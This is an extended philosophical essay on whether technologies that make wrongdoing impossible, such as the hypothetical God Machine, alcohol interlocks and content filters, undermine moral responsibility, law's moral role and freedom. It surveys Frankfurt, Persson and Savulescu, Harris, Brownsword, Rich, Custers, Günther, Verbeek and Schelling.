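2. Black also wants Jones to shoot Smith. He fears that Jones may lose his nerve, so he secretly arranges to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones hesitates.
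3. Jones doesn't hesitate. He shoots Smith, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, because Black would have made him do it. Yet Jones seems as much to blame as if Black had never existed, since Black's plan had no effect on anything Jones thought or did. If he is, Frankfurt was right to reject the principle of alternate possibilities, the claim that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise.

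Persson and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to praise. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she started to decide wrongly. She decides rightly on her own, so the mechanism never acts. Her reasons are the same as those of someone without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why she deserves less praise. They say that praise depends on what actually led to the decision.

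This is a strong argument, but philosophers have disputed Frankfurt's example for decades. David Widerker and Robert Kane, among others, ask how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones's choice was determined in advance, and many philosophers who think responsibility requires alternatives deny that such a choice is free. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide either way until the last moment, so he has an alternative.

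The God Machine has the same problem, and its two settings deal with it differently. If it acts just after a decision, people remain free to decide to commit murder, but not to carry it out. If it acts just before, it has to predict the decision before the person makes it. Someone who believes that free choices are unpredictable will doubt that this is possible.

### When the machine does act

Frankfurt's example shows at most that people remain responsible when a potential intervener does not act. The God Machine would sometimes have to act, for example in the case of a man who has spent a week thinking about poisoning his brother for an inheritance.

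Suppose the machine steps in just before he decides. He never chose murder, so nobody can blame him for choosing it, although they could blame him for the week of scheming and any poison he bought. He also gets no credit for his brother's survival, because the machine changed his mind.

Now suppose the intervention comes just after he has decided, without being forced, to kill. He is about as blameworthy as a would-be killer whose gun jams. But he no longer knows this, because he either forgets the plan or believes he changed his mind, and his brother goes on treating him as before. If he believes he changed his mind, he may congratulate himself on a change of heart he never had.

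*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment and What they Reveal* argues that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or anyone else warranted praise for abstaining from gross wrongs. Nobody notices the interventions, so a woman who has never hurt anyone can't tell whether she or the machine deserves the credit. She may still deserve it, and the machine's builders could let her find out by having it report each intervention.

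Reporting would also address part of a complaint in Harris's book, that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever they might learn from atrocities would not justify the harm. They cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. This is a good reason to prevent the murder, but not to erase the would-be murderer's memory of deciding on it. If he knew what he had been ready to do, he could feel remorse, or at least stay away from his brother.

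### The exchange of 2016

In *How to Be Good*, Harris calls the God Machine horrific and compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. He also likens the person in Persson and Savulescu's thought experiment to someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked and who isn't free to leave, even if she is content to stay.

Persson and Savulescu agree that she can't leave, but they insist that she stays freely, because a lock she doesn't know about doesn't influence her deliberation. They then suppose that she doesn't know whether the door is locked and could get up and check, but doesn't bother because she wants to stay anyway. It would be strange, they argue, if the freedom of her staying depended on a lock she freely chose not to test. They also think the slavery comparison is a wild exaggeration, since the machine restricts people only a little, as laws do.

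Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that John Locke, who invented the locked room in the seventeenth century, drew the opposite lesson from it. Locke's man stays in the room voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. Harris adds three cases of his own:

- Officials have secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out.
- A seriously ill man keeps a store of painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable. The God Machine swaps them for sugar pills, and he dies naturally without having needed them.
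- The machine wipes out Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has occasion to speak it again.

He says that in each case someone has suffered a real loss without knowing it. He is surely right about the passport. Being able to leave a country is worth something to a person who stays, and taking that ability away wrongs her even if she never notices.

But the cases do not show that she deserves any less credit for staying at home. If she stayed to look after her father, she did so out of love, whatever the officials had done to her passport. Persson and Savulescu therefore have the stronger argument about praise, and Harris has the stronger argument about liberty. Harris had earlier rebuked his opponents for bringing up praise at all, saying "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty" (quoted in Pugh, 2017, *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the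 Parity Principle*).

If liberty is the issue, however, Harris's three examples differ from murder. People are entitled to travel and to speak Italian, and many would say they are also entitled to end their own lives when gravely ill, but nobody is entitled to commit murder. Persson and Savulescu hold that the freedom to commit acts like murder has vanishingly little value compared with the harm to the victims, and none of Harris's examples counts against that.

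*Moral Blindness* also accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. It says that in 2008 they wanted measures to *ensure* that nobody caused a catastrophe, but now they speak of improving people's motives. Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Enharrisment* that these are different things. Moral enhancement improves motives and need not undermine freedom. The God Machine does undermine freedom, and they do not count it as moral enhancement. They argue that it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being.

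This concession narrows the dispute to how much freedom matters compared with preventing harm. Harris had already said that he would not want to give up freedom even to survive, though he admitted that he might lack the courage to refuse. He can make that choice for himself, but a murder victim has not agreed to die for the murderer's freedom. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, compares his position with the free-will defence in theology, which holds that God permits evil because the freedom to do evil is worth having despite its terrible results. People who find that defence unconvincing have no obvious reason to accept the same argument against machines that prevent harm.

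### The kindly master

Sparrow's objection to the God Machine does not depend on whether Frankfurt was right. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a benevolent master never interferes with his slave. The slave does as he likes but is still unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy. Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates people in the same way even when it does not intervene, since a technique that can remove a wish to kill could remove any other wish.

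Harris's book raises a similar worry, and Persson and Savulescu's answer to it weakens their case. They suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts that the machine prevents. This might meet the objection, since on Pettit's view power need not dominate people who effectively control it. But they add that some acts must stay permanently on the forbidden list and others on the permitted list, and that the machine should interfere if members of the assembly were about to decide to move one of these acts. The assembly would then no longer control the machine, because the machine could change members' minds about its own powers.

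Sparrow's argument gets weaker as the machine's powers get narrower. An alcohol lock can stop one car from starting, but it cannot change what the driver wants. Sparrow himself thinks we can learn little from the God Machine about the ethics of more mundane technologies for reshaping people's dispositions, which is a good reason not to apply the results directly to cars and chatbots.

### Stopping the act or changing the choice

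One part of the debate does carry over. Pugh finds that Harris moves between two kinds of freedom, the freedom to *do* wrong and the freedom to *choose* to do wrong. Pugh illustrates the difference with the Ludovico technique from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The treatment makes Alex, a violent young man, so sick whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone that he cannot go through with it. On Pugh's reading, this takes away his freedom of action. A revised technique that altered his feelings so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of choice.

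| What stands in the way | Can the person decide to do the wrong? | Can the person carry it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal law | Yes | Yes, at the risk of punishment |
| An alcohol lock | Yes | Not in that car |
| The Ludovico technique | Yes | No |
| The God Machine, acting just after the decision | Yes, for an instant | No |
| The God Machine, acting just before the decision | No | No |

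The distinction matters morally because people can restrict the freedom to act without much regret. Pugh cites Christoph Bublitz, who thinks that bystanders ought to stop a murder even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to act, but that interfering with freedom of choice would be deeply problematic. On Bublitz's view, then, an alcohol lock on a drunk driver's car is far easier to defend than the God Machine.

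The lock also leaves people more to be blamed for. If the woman from the dinner blows into the tube hoping to drive home drunk, she has tried to do something dangerous, and only the lock stopped her. People blame a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket, and they can blame her on the same grounds. She also knows what she tried to do, because she saw the lamp turn red. A man who asks a chatbot how to poison his brother, and gets a refusal, is in a similar position. He is to blame for his intention, which the refusal doesn't change.

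A filter that silently deletes threats also leaves the sender to blame, since he chose to threaten someone and believes the message arrived. A system that altered his mood until he no longer wanted to send threats would be closer to the God Machine, even if it worked slowly and imperfectly.

Frankfurt's argument is harder to apply to praise than to blame, because it works best when the person doesn't know that someone is waiting to intervene, and people usually know about real blocks. A driver with an alcohol lock knows it is there, and as Pugh notes, following Aristotle, people deliberate about what they believe is in their power. If she calls a taxi after three glasses of wine, she may be thinking of other road users, or she may simply need another way home. Her act has worth if her concern for others would have been enough by itself, but an onlooker can't easily tell, and she may not be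 sure herself. Turning down a lift from a drunk friend whose car has no lock would be better evidence of her motives.

Pugh also offers a reading of Harris on which even the best motives would not be enough, because a person is responsible in the way that matters to Harris only if her choices make a real difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the murder won't happen whatever she decides, so her decision doesn't affect whether the victim lives. Similarly, the woman's locked car keeps the road equally safe from her whatever she chooses. This does deprive her of a share in keeping the road safe, but Harris still has to explain why that share is worth more than the safety itself. Pugh thinks Harris's objection does not adequately explain this.

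### Worth and character

To say that a blocked person's conduct lacks moral worth is to judge particular acts, and it doesn't imply that blocking makes the person worse. If a man tries to drive home drunk every Friday and a breathalyser lock on his car stops him every time, he earns no credit for the crashes that never happen. But he was willing to drive drunk before the lock was fitted, and he may be no worse now, or he may have grown ashamed of being stopped.

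The reverse is also possible. The woman may leave her car at home tonight out of real concern for cyclists, which gives her conduct full moral worth. But over ten years with the lock, that concern might fade because she rarely needs to act on it. Whether this happens is an empirical question that arguments about Jones and Black cannot settle.

The second claim matters more in deciding what to build. A person who is blocked from doing wrong loses some moral credit, but she can earn credit in the many parts of life where no machine blocks her. If blocking also worsens her character, she endangers other people whenever she drives a car without a lock, so even someone who cares only about the victims has reason to find out whether it does.

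## The case that law loses its moral role when wrongdoing is impossible

Machines that prevent harm could change a community even if all its members kept their skills and character. When lawmakers ban drunk driving, they try to reduce crashes, but they also declare publicly that endangering other road users is wrong. Drivers can then choose whether to obey, and are held responsible if they don't. If cars won't start for drunk drivers, the roads may be safer, but it no longer matters whether drivers agree that driving drunk is wrong. Some legal scholars think a society that replaced enough of its rules with such technology would lose something valuable.

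How much of its moral role the law would lose depends on the rule. Nearly everyone accepts the ban on drunk driving, but blasphemy bans are contested in many places that have them. Suppose one such country makes every messaging app filter out blasphemous posts before anyone can read them. An argument that works against this filter may not work against the alcohol lock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

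### Brownsword: from "ought" to "can"

In December 2018 a drone closed Gatwick airport, near London, for two days. Some people called for stricter rules, and the government extended the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone there. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the episode to contrast two ways of governing. Regulators can use rules to tell people what they ought to do, or they can use technological measures that, at their strictest, only determine what people can and cannot do. Brownsword calls the second approach technological management, and his book *Law, Technology and Society* examines a world that relies on it more and more to control crime and protect health and the environment.

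In earlier work, including *Lost in Translation* (2011), Brownsword distinguishes three kinds of signal that regulators can send. They could tell the woman from the dinner that drunk drivers kill people, which is a moral reason not to drive. They could tell her she will lose her licence, which is a prudential reason. Or they could stop her car from starting, which gives her no reason and leaves her nothing to decide about that car.

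His argument begins with a moral community, whose members try to do the right thing because it is right. Such a community has to keep giving its members moral reasons for acting. Fines and cameras already weaken the appeal to those reasons by turning attention to self-interest, although a driver can still think about cyclists' safety rather than the fine. Technological management removes that appeal altogether. As it covers more of life, the community makes fewer moral demands of its members, until they may all behave perfectly without anyone expecting them to care about right and wrong.

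John Harris objects to blocking because it takes away a person's freedom to fall, whereas Brownsword objects on behalf of the community. Pointing out that the woman can still deserve credit for calling a taxi therefore doesn't answer Brownsword's objection.

His argument assumes that the machine replaces the moral appeal, but a machine that prevents drunk driving doesn't have to. Lawmakers can keep drunk driving illegal, and driving instructors can go on explaining the offence. People who lock their front doors still think burglary is wrong. The argument fits the blasphemy filter better, because a government that has failed to persuade its citizens that blasphemy is wrong would no longer need to try.

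Brownsword does not reject technological management outright. He thinks regulators' first responsibility is to maintain the essential conditions for human social existence, which he calls the commons. A measure that keeps people from killing each other on the roads is easier to defend on that ground than one that protects a religion from insult.

### Rich: "shouldn't" and "can't"

Michael Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), draws a similar line. Ordinary crime-fighting tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, while an impossibility structure makes it so that they "can't". Rich, an American law professor, uses the term for government measures with three features:

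- The government is behind it, either directly, through a law, or indirectly, say by withholding benefits from carmakers who leave the device out. A homeowner who puts bars on her own windows has not created an impossibility structure.
- It makes the crime practically impossible and not just unwise. A camera that catches every driver who runs a red light is only a very good deterrent. A device that brakes the car at a red light would be an impossibility structure.
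- It applies to everyone, without a court having found that a particular person is dangerous. An interlock in a convicted drunk driver's car does not count, but a requirement to put one in every new car does.

By this definition, a chatbot's refusal is not an impossibility structure if the company chose it without government pressure, however many people it affects.

Rich wants legislators to weigh each proposal separately. Besides preventing crimes, such a measure keeps people out of prison and treats everyone alike, whereas police and prosecutors have to choose whom to pursue and may be swayed by race or politics. The drawbacks include lost autonomy and privacy for the people it restricts, interference with parents and other third parties, and the cost of the technology. Some offenders will also get around it, and if the police have moved on to other crimes by then, the most determined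 offenders may escape punishment. Other drawbacks concern the moral role of law.

The first is a loss of moral education. When a court punishes an offender, it teaches the offender and everyone else what the community condemns. If nobody can commit the crime, the courts have nobody to punish. Rich concludes that the better a measure prevents crime, the more it weakens this teaching.

Rich also lists a benefit that seems to cancel this cost. When hardly anyone does something, people may come to think of it as "not done" and put pressure on the few who still do it. But he adds that pressure to conform is not in itself a moral lesson. Someone who never drives drunk because nobody else does may not know why it is wrong.

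Rich supports the claim about education with legal scholarship rather than measurements of what people learn from others' trials. He also credits years of public campaigning with building norms against drunk driving, and campaigners could continue after every car had a sensor. In the blasphemy case, opponents of the ban would be glad if courts stopped teaching that blasphemy is wrong. They would still miss the trials, because a trial lets the public see someone punished for a joke and ask whether the law is just.

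A block can also make it harder to tell who meant to do wrong. Rich makes this point while discussing who should pay for the technology. A careful woman who isn't sure whether she is over the limit would normally take a taxi, but with an ignition lock in her car, she can try to start it and rely on the lock to stop her if she is over. To an observer, she looks the same as someone who hoped to drive home drunk. A failed attempt is normally good evidence of a guilty mind, but it is much weaker evidence when everyone knows the machine is there to catch mistakes.

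Another problem is that some lawbreaking is justified. A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital, and a captain may enter a forbidden port to escape a storm. Prosecutors usually drop such cases, or courts accept a defence of necessity. If a machine prevents the act, nobody can be merciful afterwards, and the injured person may die. An emergency exception would help, but people would abuse it.

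Finally, a block can stifle debate about the rule it enforces. Legislatures pass criminal laws and courts apply them in public, so people who think a law unjust know what to complain about. When a block removes an option, people may not notice, or may not know that the government is responsible. Rich fears that laws enforced this way may never change, even when people's values do.

### The drunk-driving sensor

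Rich applies his list to the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the US government and carmakers began developing in 2008. It measures alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, so sober drivers don't have to blow into a tube. He assumes that the system works well and that the government requires it in all new cars. Congress has since told regulators to require technology of this kind.

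The benefits are large. The sensor would save lives and spare the police much of the work of catching drunk drivers. Police made more than 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests in 2010. The sensor would also make roadside checkpoints unnecessary. Police generally arrest about one in a hundred drivers stopped at checkpoints, and critics say police can use them to target poor neighbourhoods.

On the other side, nobody has a right to drive drunk, and the ban exists mainly to protect other people. Rich expects resistance mostly from drivers near the limit. In 2010, nearly 10,000 deaths involved drivers over the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, but more than 6,000 of those deaths involved a driver above 0.15. Juries tend to sympathise with people who were barely over the limit.

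Rich would nevertheless set the sensor slightly below the limit, stopping a few legal drivers in order to miss as few drunk ones as possible. He acknowledges that this reverses the old legal maxim that punishing one innocent person is worse than letting ten guilty ones escape. He argues that a car that won't start does far less damage to someone's life than a criminal conviction.

The costs to law's moral role are small in the case of drunk driving. Some people will still manage to drive drunk, and courts will still punish them and people who drive on other drugs, so the public will keep hearing that driving while impaired is wrong. As an example of justified lawbreaking, Rich imagines a husband who is over the limit when his wife goes into labour and nobody else can drive her to hospital. He thinks such emergencies are very rare, and that drunk people are poor judges of what counts as one.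 Without a way to bypass the technology, the husband might also stay sober as the birth approached. Rich finds these points inconclusive and leaves open whether there should be a bypass. He also doesn't think people need to break the ban on drunk driving to expose a deep injustice, although the ban has critics.

He never gives a plain yes or no, but his analysis favours the sensor if it is accurate and reliable, inspectors test it every year, the law strictly limits what happens to the data, and the government pays. He calls drunk driving "low hanging fruit" for this kind of measure because a measurement more or less defines the crime, but he says the legal problems are tangled even here. He also worries that people who have got used to the sensor may look less carefully at a device that prevents speeding, and then at devices unrelated to traffic.

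The blasphemy filter does much worse on the same list. Blasphemy has no measurable definition, so the filter would also delete satire and scholarship. Rich points out that American constitutional law is especially restrictive of measures that stop speech before anyone hears it. The filter would also suppress some of the posts in which people argued that the ban was wrong.

### Breaking a rule in order to change it

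Mildred and Richard Loving, an interracial couple, could challenge Virginia's ban on their marriage because the state had convicted them of breaking it. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 1967. If Virginia had been able to make such marriages impossible, the Lovings would have had no convictions to appeal. Rich gives similar examples involving a man who burned an American flag and two men convicted under a Texas law against gay sex.

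Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that when technology enforces the law perfectly, people can no longer disobey unjust laws. Unjust legal systems often have unjust procedures for changing the law, as South Africa did under apartheid, so the people who suffer most may have to disobey before anyone will negotiate with them. Perfect enforcement also bypasses judges, who could excuse a man for speeding because his wife's waters had just broken, and police, who can ignore someone crossing an empty street against the lights at night. If a private platform designs the system, even the legislature may have had no say in it.

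Custers uses blasphemy laws to show how outdated rules normally fall out of use. Many Western countries stopped enforcing theirs in the 1970s and 1980s because police and prosecutors had more important things to do, and many have since repealed them. A filter isn't limited by staff time, so it could go on deleting posts for blasphemy long after most people had stopped caring about it.

Custers compares this process to evolution. Lawbreaking and lenient enforcement produce variation, like mutations in DNA, and the rules that best fit a society's changing values survive. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because mutations occur at random, whereas protesters break a law openly and say why. Custers also says that most deviations from rules do no good, and a drunk driver who tricks his alcohol lock tells society nothing about whether the law is fair. So the argument gives a good reason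 to leave people able to break the blasphemy law, but hardly any reason to leave them able to drive drunk.

Even when a rule is contested, making it hard to break does not always stifle debate. In the 1970s US regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped people from driving without a seat belt. Rich recounts that the outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement. The device was unlikely to stifle debate because it annoyed ordinary drivers every day and they knew whom to blame. The danger that Rich and Custers describe is greater when a block is hard to notice or affects only a minority that cannot outvote everyone else. The blasphemy filter could meet both conditions.

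Rademacher (2020), in *Of New Technologies and Old Laws*, asks whether people need a "right to violate the law" to protect them from such systems. Older constitutional objections held that surveillance makes innocent people nervous about how they behave and sweeps up many who have done nothing wrong. Rademacher thinks these objections lose force as AI gets better at identifying actual violations, and he looks for criteria that would limit even machines that rarely make mistakes. He finds Rich's approach too weak because it only weighs each case separately. German law already sets one such limit by requiring that drivers be able to override automated driving functions at any time.

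Despite the title of his paper, Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron, since rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to follow. He would instead let officials decline to enforce a rule as long as they explained why. This keeps some flexibility but brings back the unequal treatment that Rich hoped to get rid of, because police may let off the people they find sympathetic. Discretion after the fact also doesn't help someone whose car won't start, unless an official can unlock it.

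### Günther: a machine in place of the will

The sociologist Bruno Latour described a speed bump as a speed limit that engineers have translated into concrete. Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that AI goes further. A driver still has to brake for a speed bump, but a control module slows the car without her, and she can't stop it. She no longer really obeys the speed limit, because the machine has replaced her will.

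AI could also change the rules themselves. Günther, a law professor in Frankfurt, borrows an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagine a "microdirective" that sets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver with twelve years' experience, on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. If the car also enforces the limit, the driver doesn't need to know it.

Günther gives two warnings about a society that moves in this direction. The first is that the state would know which directive applied to each citizen, but citizens would know only their own. They could no longer put themselves in one another's place, and Günther expects solidarity between them to break down. An alcohol lock would create this problem if it used personal data to work out each driver's tolerance instead of applying the same limit to everyone. The woman's car might not start after three glasses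 of wine while her friend's did, and neither of them could tell whether that was fair.

His second warning is about responsibility. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to make the law as well as live under it. They hold one another responsible because they assume that everyone can understand a rule, see what it requires in a particular case and choose to follow it. They can also demand that lawmakers justify the rule. People have no right to break the law, but Günther thinks following a rule differs from running a program partly because people can always break the rule. If machines made and enforced all the rules, nobody would need these abilities, and he fears that people would lose them, along with the ability to criticise the system they lived under.

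He makes an important exception. He asks why cars should not have chips that keep to the speed limit or detect drunk drivers, and grants that it would be hard to object in public to the aim of preventing such harm. He says that what matters is how far the process goes, and that a society can have both technology and responsibility until one starts to replace the other. But he doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point. His prediction that moral abilities will wither also rests on other scholars' arguments, not on observations of people who live with such machines. The warning about personalised rules is more secure, because people cannot compare rules they are not allowed to see, whatever happens to their moral abilities.

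### When the block expresses a judgment

All these arguments treat the block as something officials or engineers impose on people, but citizens can also choose it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, which Günther cites as an early case of technical prevention, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope holds him against his will at that moment, but he chose it when he could think clearly. A community that votes for alcohol locks makes a similar decision, since many of its members know they judge badly after a few drinks.

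Latour would add that the lock then has moral content. *How can you design moral technology?*, part of a FutureLearn course, reports his view that a car that won't start until the driver buckles up contains "congealed morality". On this view, people who complain of moral decline overlook how much morality is already built into their surroundings.

A proposal to block an act may lead to a more honest debate than the law against it did. Rich observes that citizens sometimes put up with a strict law because they expect the police to enforce it loosely. If a sensor will enforce the limit every time, they have to decide whether they think someone barely over it is doing wrong. He sees the debate about sensors as a chance to bring the law back in line with what people believe. A country that debated a blasphemy filter might likewise discover that most of its citizens had never wanted the ban to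 work.

This reply succeeds only if the debate happens and people can see what they are agreeing to. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether the American philosopher Lon Fuller's tests for good laws, which include being public and clear, could also apply to technology. If governments had to announce and explain every block, people would at least know which options they had lost. Brownsword (2020), in *Law, technology, and society*, goes further and proposes a "triple licence". Regulators could use a technological measure only if it respected the conditions that every human community needs, fitted the particular community's basic values, and was acceptable to the public on balance. A community that cared a great deal about people doing right for the right reason could refuse the second licence.

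The comparison with Odysseus has a weakness, because he tied up only himself, while a majority that votes for a block also ties up the minority. This does little harm with drunk driving, since people who voted against the locks still have no right to endanger others. But a blasphemy filter would express the majority's judgment and silence the people who dispute it.

Even a block that everyone once wanted can lose its moral meaning over time. The woman from the dinner may remember the debate about alcohol locks and know why her car has one. Her seventeen-year-old son, who missed the debate, may see the lock as no more a moral judgment than the need to charge the battery. Lawmakers could address this by having the requirement expire every ten years unless they voted to renew it. They would then have to make the case for it again, and by then the son would be old enough to vote.

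## The case for preventing the harm

Defenders of letting machines block harmful acts start with the people who would otherwise get hurt, while the arguments so far have mostly concerned the person a machine stops or the community that installs it. They add that technology already steers people's conduct, so engineers should design it to do so well, and that sensible people have always used locks, rules and promises to keep themselves from doing wrong.

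### The victims' claim

Suppose the woman from the dinner would become wiser by learning, over many evenings, to judge for herself when not to drive. While she learns, she will sometimes drive when she shouldn't, and she may kill a cyclist who never agreed to take that risk. Even if her moral development is valuable and an alcohol lock holds it back, that doesn't justify endangering him.

The argument has exceptions, because people accept some risk so that others can learn. Learner drivers use public roads, and junior surgeons operate on real patients. But these learners have supervisors, other people need them to have these skills, and they could hardly learn them any other way. Someone who is drunk and deciding alone whether to drive home meets none of these conditions.

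Drunk driving kills thousands of people a year in the United States, though most of them are the drunk drivers. According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit. Of these, 7,494 were the drunk drivers, 1,571 were their passengers, 1,980 were in other vehicles, and 1,384 were pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any vehicle. So 3,364 of the dead, about nine a day, were outside the drunk driver's vehicle. The proportions barely changed in 2024, when NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths.

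Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist, in *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, defend a Swedish proposal to put alcohol locks in all new cars. They grant that driving after drinking is useful for getting home, but call the right to do it "rather trivial" next to other road users' right to safety. They also answer the worry that this shifts responsibility from drivers to engineers. They argue that making the police responsible for fighting crime doesn't make burglars less responsible for burglary, and that engineers can likewise have a duty to prevent crashes without drivers losing theirs.

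The critics' best reply is still that relying on locks may make drivers more dangerous in cars without them, which would create other victims.

### Small harms, small risks and harm to oneself

The victims' claim weakens as the harm gets smaller. Someone who receives an unkind message has a complaint, but the sender can apologise, and a filter that prevented every such message would burden everyone who writes one.

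The burdens of prevention count even when the harm is grave. In 2006 a Swedish government commission estimated that alcohol locks in all cars would cost about 14 billion kronor a year, roughly a third of it for inconvenience such as waiting for the device to warm up. It put the damage from drunk drivers' crashes at half that, with 1.5 billion in material costs and 5.5 billion in human suffering. Sweden's road authority expected the technology to get cheaper, and Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist assume in most of their moral argument that the locks will become worth the money.

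The harm may also be unlikely on any one occasion. The philosopher Douglas Husak, whose argument Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist discuss, points out that a typical driver with 0.1 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood is only three to seven times as likely to cause an accident as a sober one. He puts the chance of dying on a five-mile drive at one in ten million, so a tenfold increase would raise it only to one in a million. He concludes that drunk driving does not deserve prison.

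Husak's figures probably understate the danger. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. Dividing that by the number of drunk-driving deaths in 2023 gives very roughly one death per 10,000 episodes, a hundred times Husak's figure. The comparison is crude because the data come from different years and many of these drivers had drunk far more than the typical drunk driver he describes.

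Even if Husak is right about the risk, his argument counts much more against prison than against locks. A year in jail is a harsh penalty for a small risk, but a breath test before driving is a minor nuisance, as long as the device rarely stops sober people. Many tiny risks can add up to thousands of deaths, and a lock can reduce those risks without ruining anyone's life.

The victims' claim doesn't apply when the harm falls on the person who chooses it, as it did in 60 percent of the deaths in 2023. Restricting these drivers for their own good is paternalism. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough, from hard paternalism, which also overrides voluntary ones. Soft paternalism plausibly covers a very drunk person's decision to drive. It plausibly covers many alcoholics' decisions too, and estimates cited by Grill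 and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest that about half of drivers killed after drinking are alcoholics.

They also point out that a lock that protects cyclists remains justified on that ground even if it protects the driver too. People who reject paternalism should just leave the driver's own safety out when they add up the benefits. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that a strict ban on paternalistic reasons would sometimes require people to stand by while someone unintentionally kills himself.

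### Achterhuis and Verbeek: delegating morality to things

In a 1995 article, the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis complained that some environmentalists would turn every detail of life into a moral question, including how many lights people leave on and how long they shower. As FutureLearn summarises his view, nobody could live an ordinary life while constantly reflecting like this. He proposed that people stop moralising at one another and "moralise" their devices instead. A water-saving showerhead, for example, limits how much water people use, so they don't have to think about it every morning.

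This part of the argument is plausible for showers but doesn't fit drunk driving well, since few people find it exhausting to remember not to drive drunk. It also conflicts with the idea that people learn morality mainly through small decisions. The conflict is less serious than it looks, because small decisions differ in what they teach. A child who decides whether to send a cruel message can learn a lot about other people, while someone who cuts a shower short learns little about them.

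Peter-Paul Verbeek, another Dutch philosopher, gives the argument a broader basis. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), he argues that technologies always help shape what people do, whether or not anyone planned it. Engineers designed revolving doors to keep out draughts, but the doors also kept out people in wheelchairs. A designer who ignores such effects still causes them. Verbeek concludes that engineers already do ethics, even if they don't notice it, and that designing these effects deliberately is a way of taking responsibility.

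Many drivers resent speed cameras as an attack on their freedom. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* replies that their urge to speed isn't simply a free choice either. Manufacturers sell cars that can go twice the legal limit, airbags make drivers feel safe, and wide motorways encourage them to accelerate. The course suggests that fitting the cars with speed limiters would be more consistent.

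But this shows only that designers should care about their influence, not that they should block anything. A wide road encourages a driver to speed, but she can still drive slowly, whereas a speed limiter leaves her no choice. Verbeek says that moralised technology can persuade or attract people instead of forcing them. One of his examples is a couch whose pattern appears only as the fabric wears, so that its owner may grow fond of it and keep it longer.

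Achterhuis's Dutch critics accused him of attacking human freedom and dignity. Verbeek answers that laws restrict freedom too, and few people feel degraded by the ban on murder. The comparison is weaker for devices that make disobedience impossible, since people can still break a law. It works better for his example of a speed bump, which a driver can still take too fast if she accepts the damage.

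The critics' other objection was that designers would end up deciding for everyone. Unlike legislators, the engineers who choose how a car or a chatbot responds usually don't answer to voters. Verbeek takes this objection more seriously. He replies that if morality were left out of the discussion, designers would still shape people's behaviour but nobody else would have a say, which he thinks would be the real technocracy.

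Verbeek's remedy is to open up the design process. In a method called constructive technology assessment, designers, companies, users and pressure groups meet while a product is in development and try to agree on its design. Verbeek wants them also to ask how it will change people's behaviour. He admits they can't foresee everything, since people find new uses for things. The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing.

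This is a good answer for a showerhead, because most people can accept the result. It is less convincing for a filter that removes blasphemous messages, because the believers and satirists at the meeting may never agree, and somebody will still have to decide. Meetings about a single product also can't settle how many blocks a society should have in total.

Delegating a task to a device doesn't make the device responsible for it. Latour treated speed bumps as moral actors because they enforce the same rule as a police officer. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, replies that artifacts can't deliberate about right and wrong, and nobody holds them responsible. He calls them "moral factors", things that affect how well people behave and what happens as a result. If a lock fails, the people who designed it, sold it or relied on it are still responsible for the failure.

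### Binding oneself in advance

People routinely make it harder for themselves to do what they expect to regret. The economist Thomas Schelling's lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) gives many examples. Someone who can't get up in the morning puts the alarm clock across the room. Schelling knows he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would pay extra for it.

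An alcohol lock can work in the same way. Suppose the woman from the dinner has one fitted at her own expense after a frightening drive home. When it stops her car, it enforces a decision she made while sober. She has also used some of the practical wisdom critics fear she will lose, because she noticed a weakness in herself and planned for it.

But she may object when the time comes. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, then demanded that they untie him once he heard the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking graduate students how the crew could know which Ulysses to trust.

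Schelling thinks helpers usually side with the earlier self, "the one to whom we have to explain our own behavior tomorrow". If a man asks his friends to keep his car keys, then gets drunk and demands them back, his friends should refuse. But Schelling warns against assuming that the earlier or calmer self is always right. He notes that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never gets to argue its case. A girl with anorexia may also take steps to stop herself from eating later, and a good friend would not help her do it.

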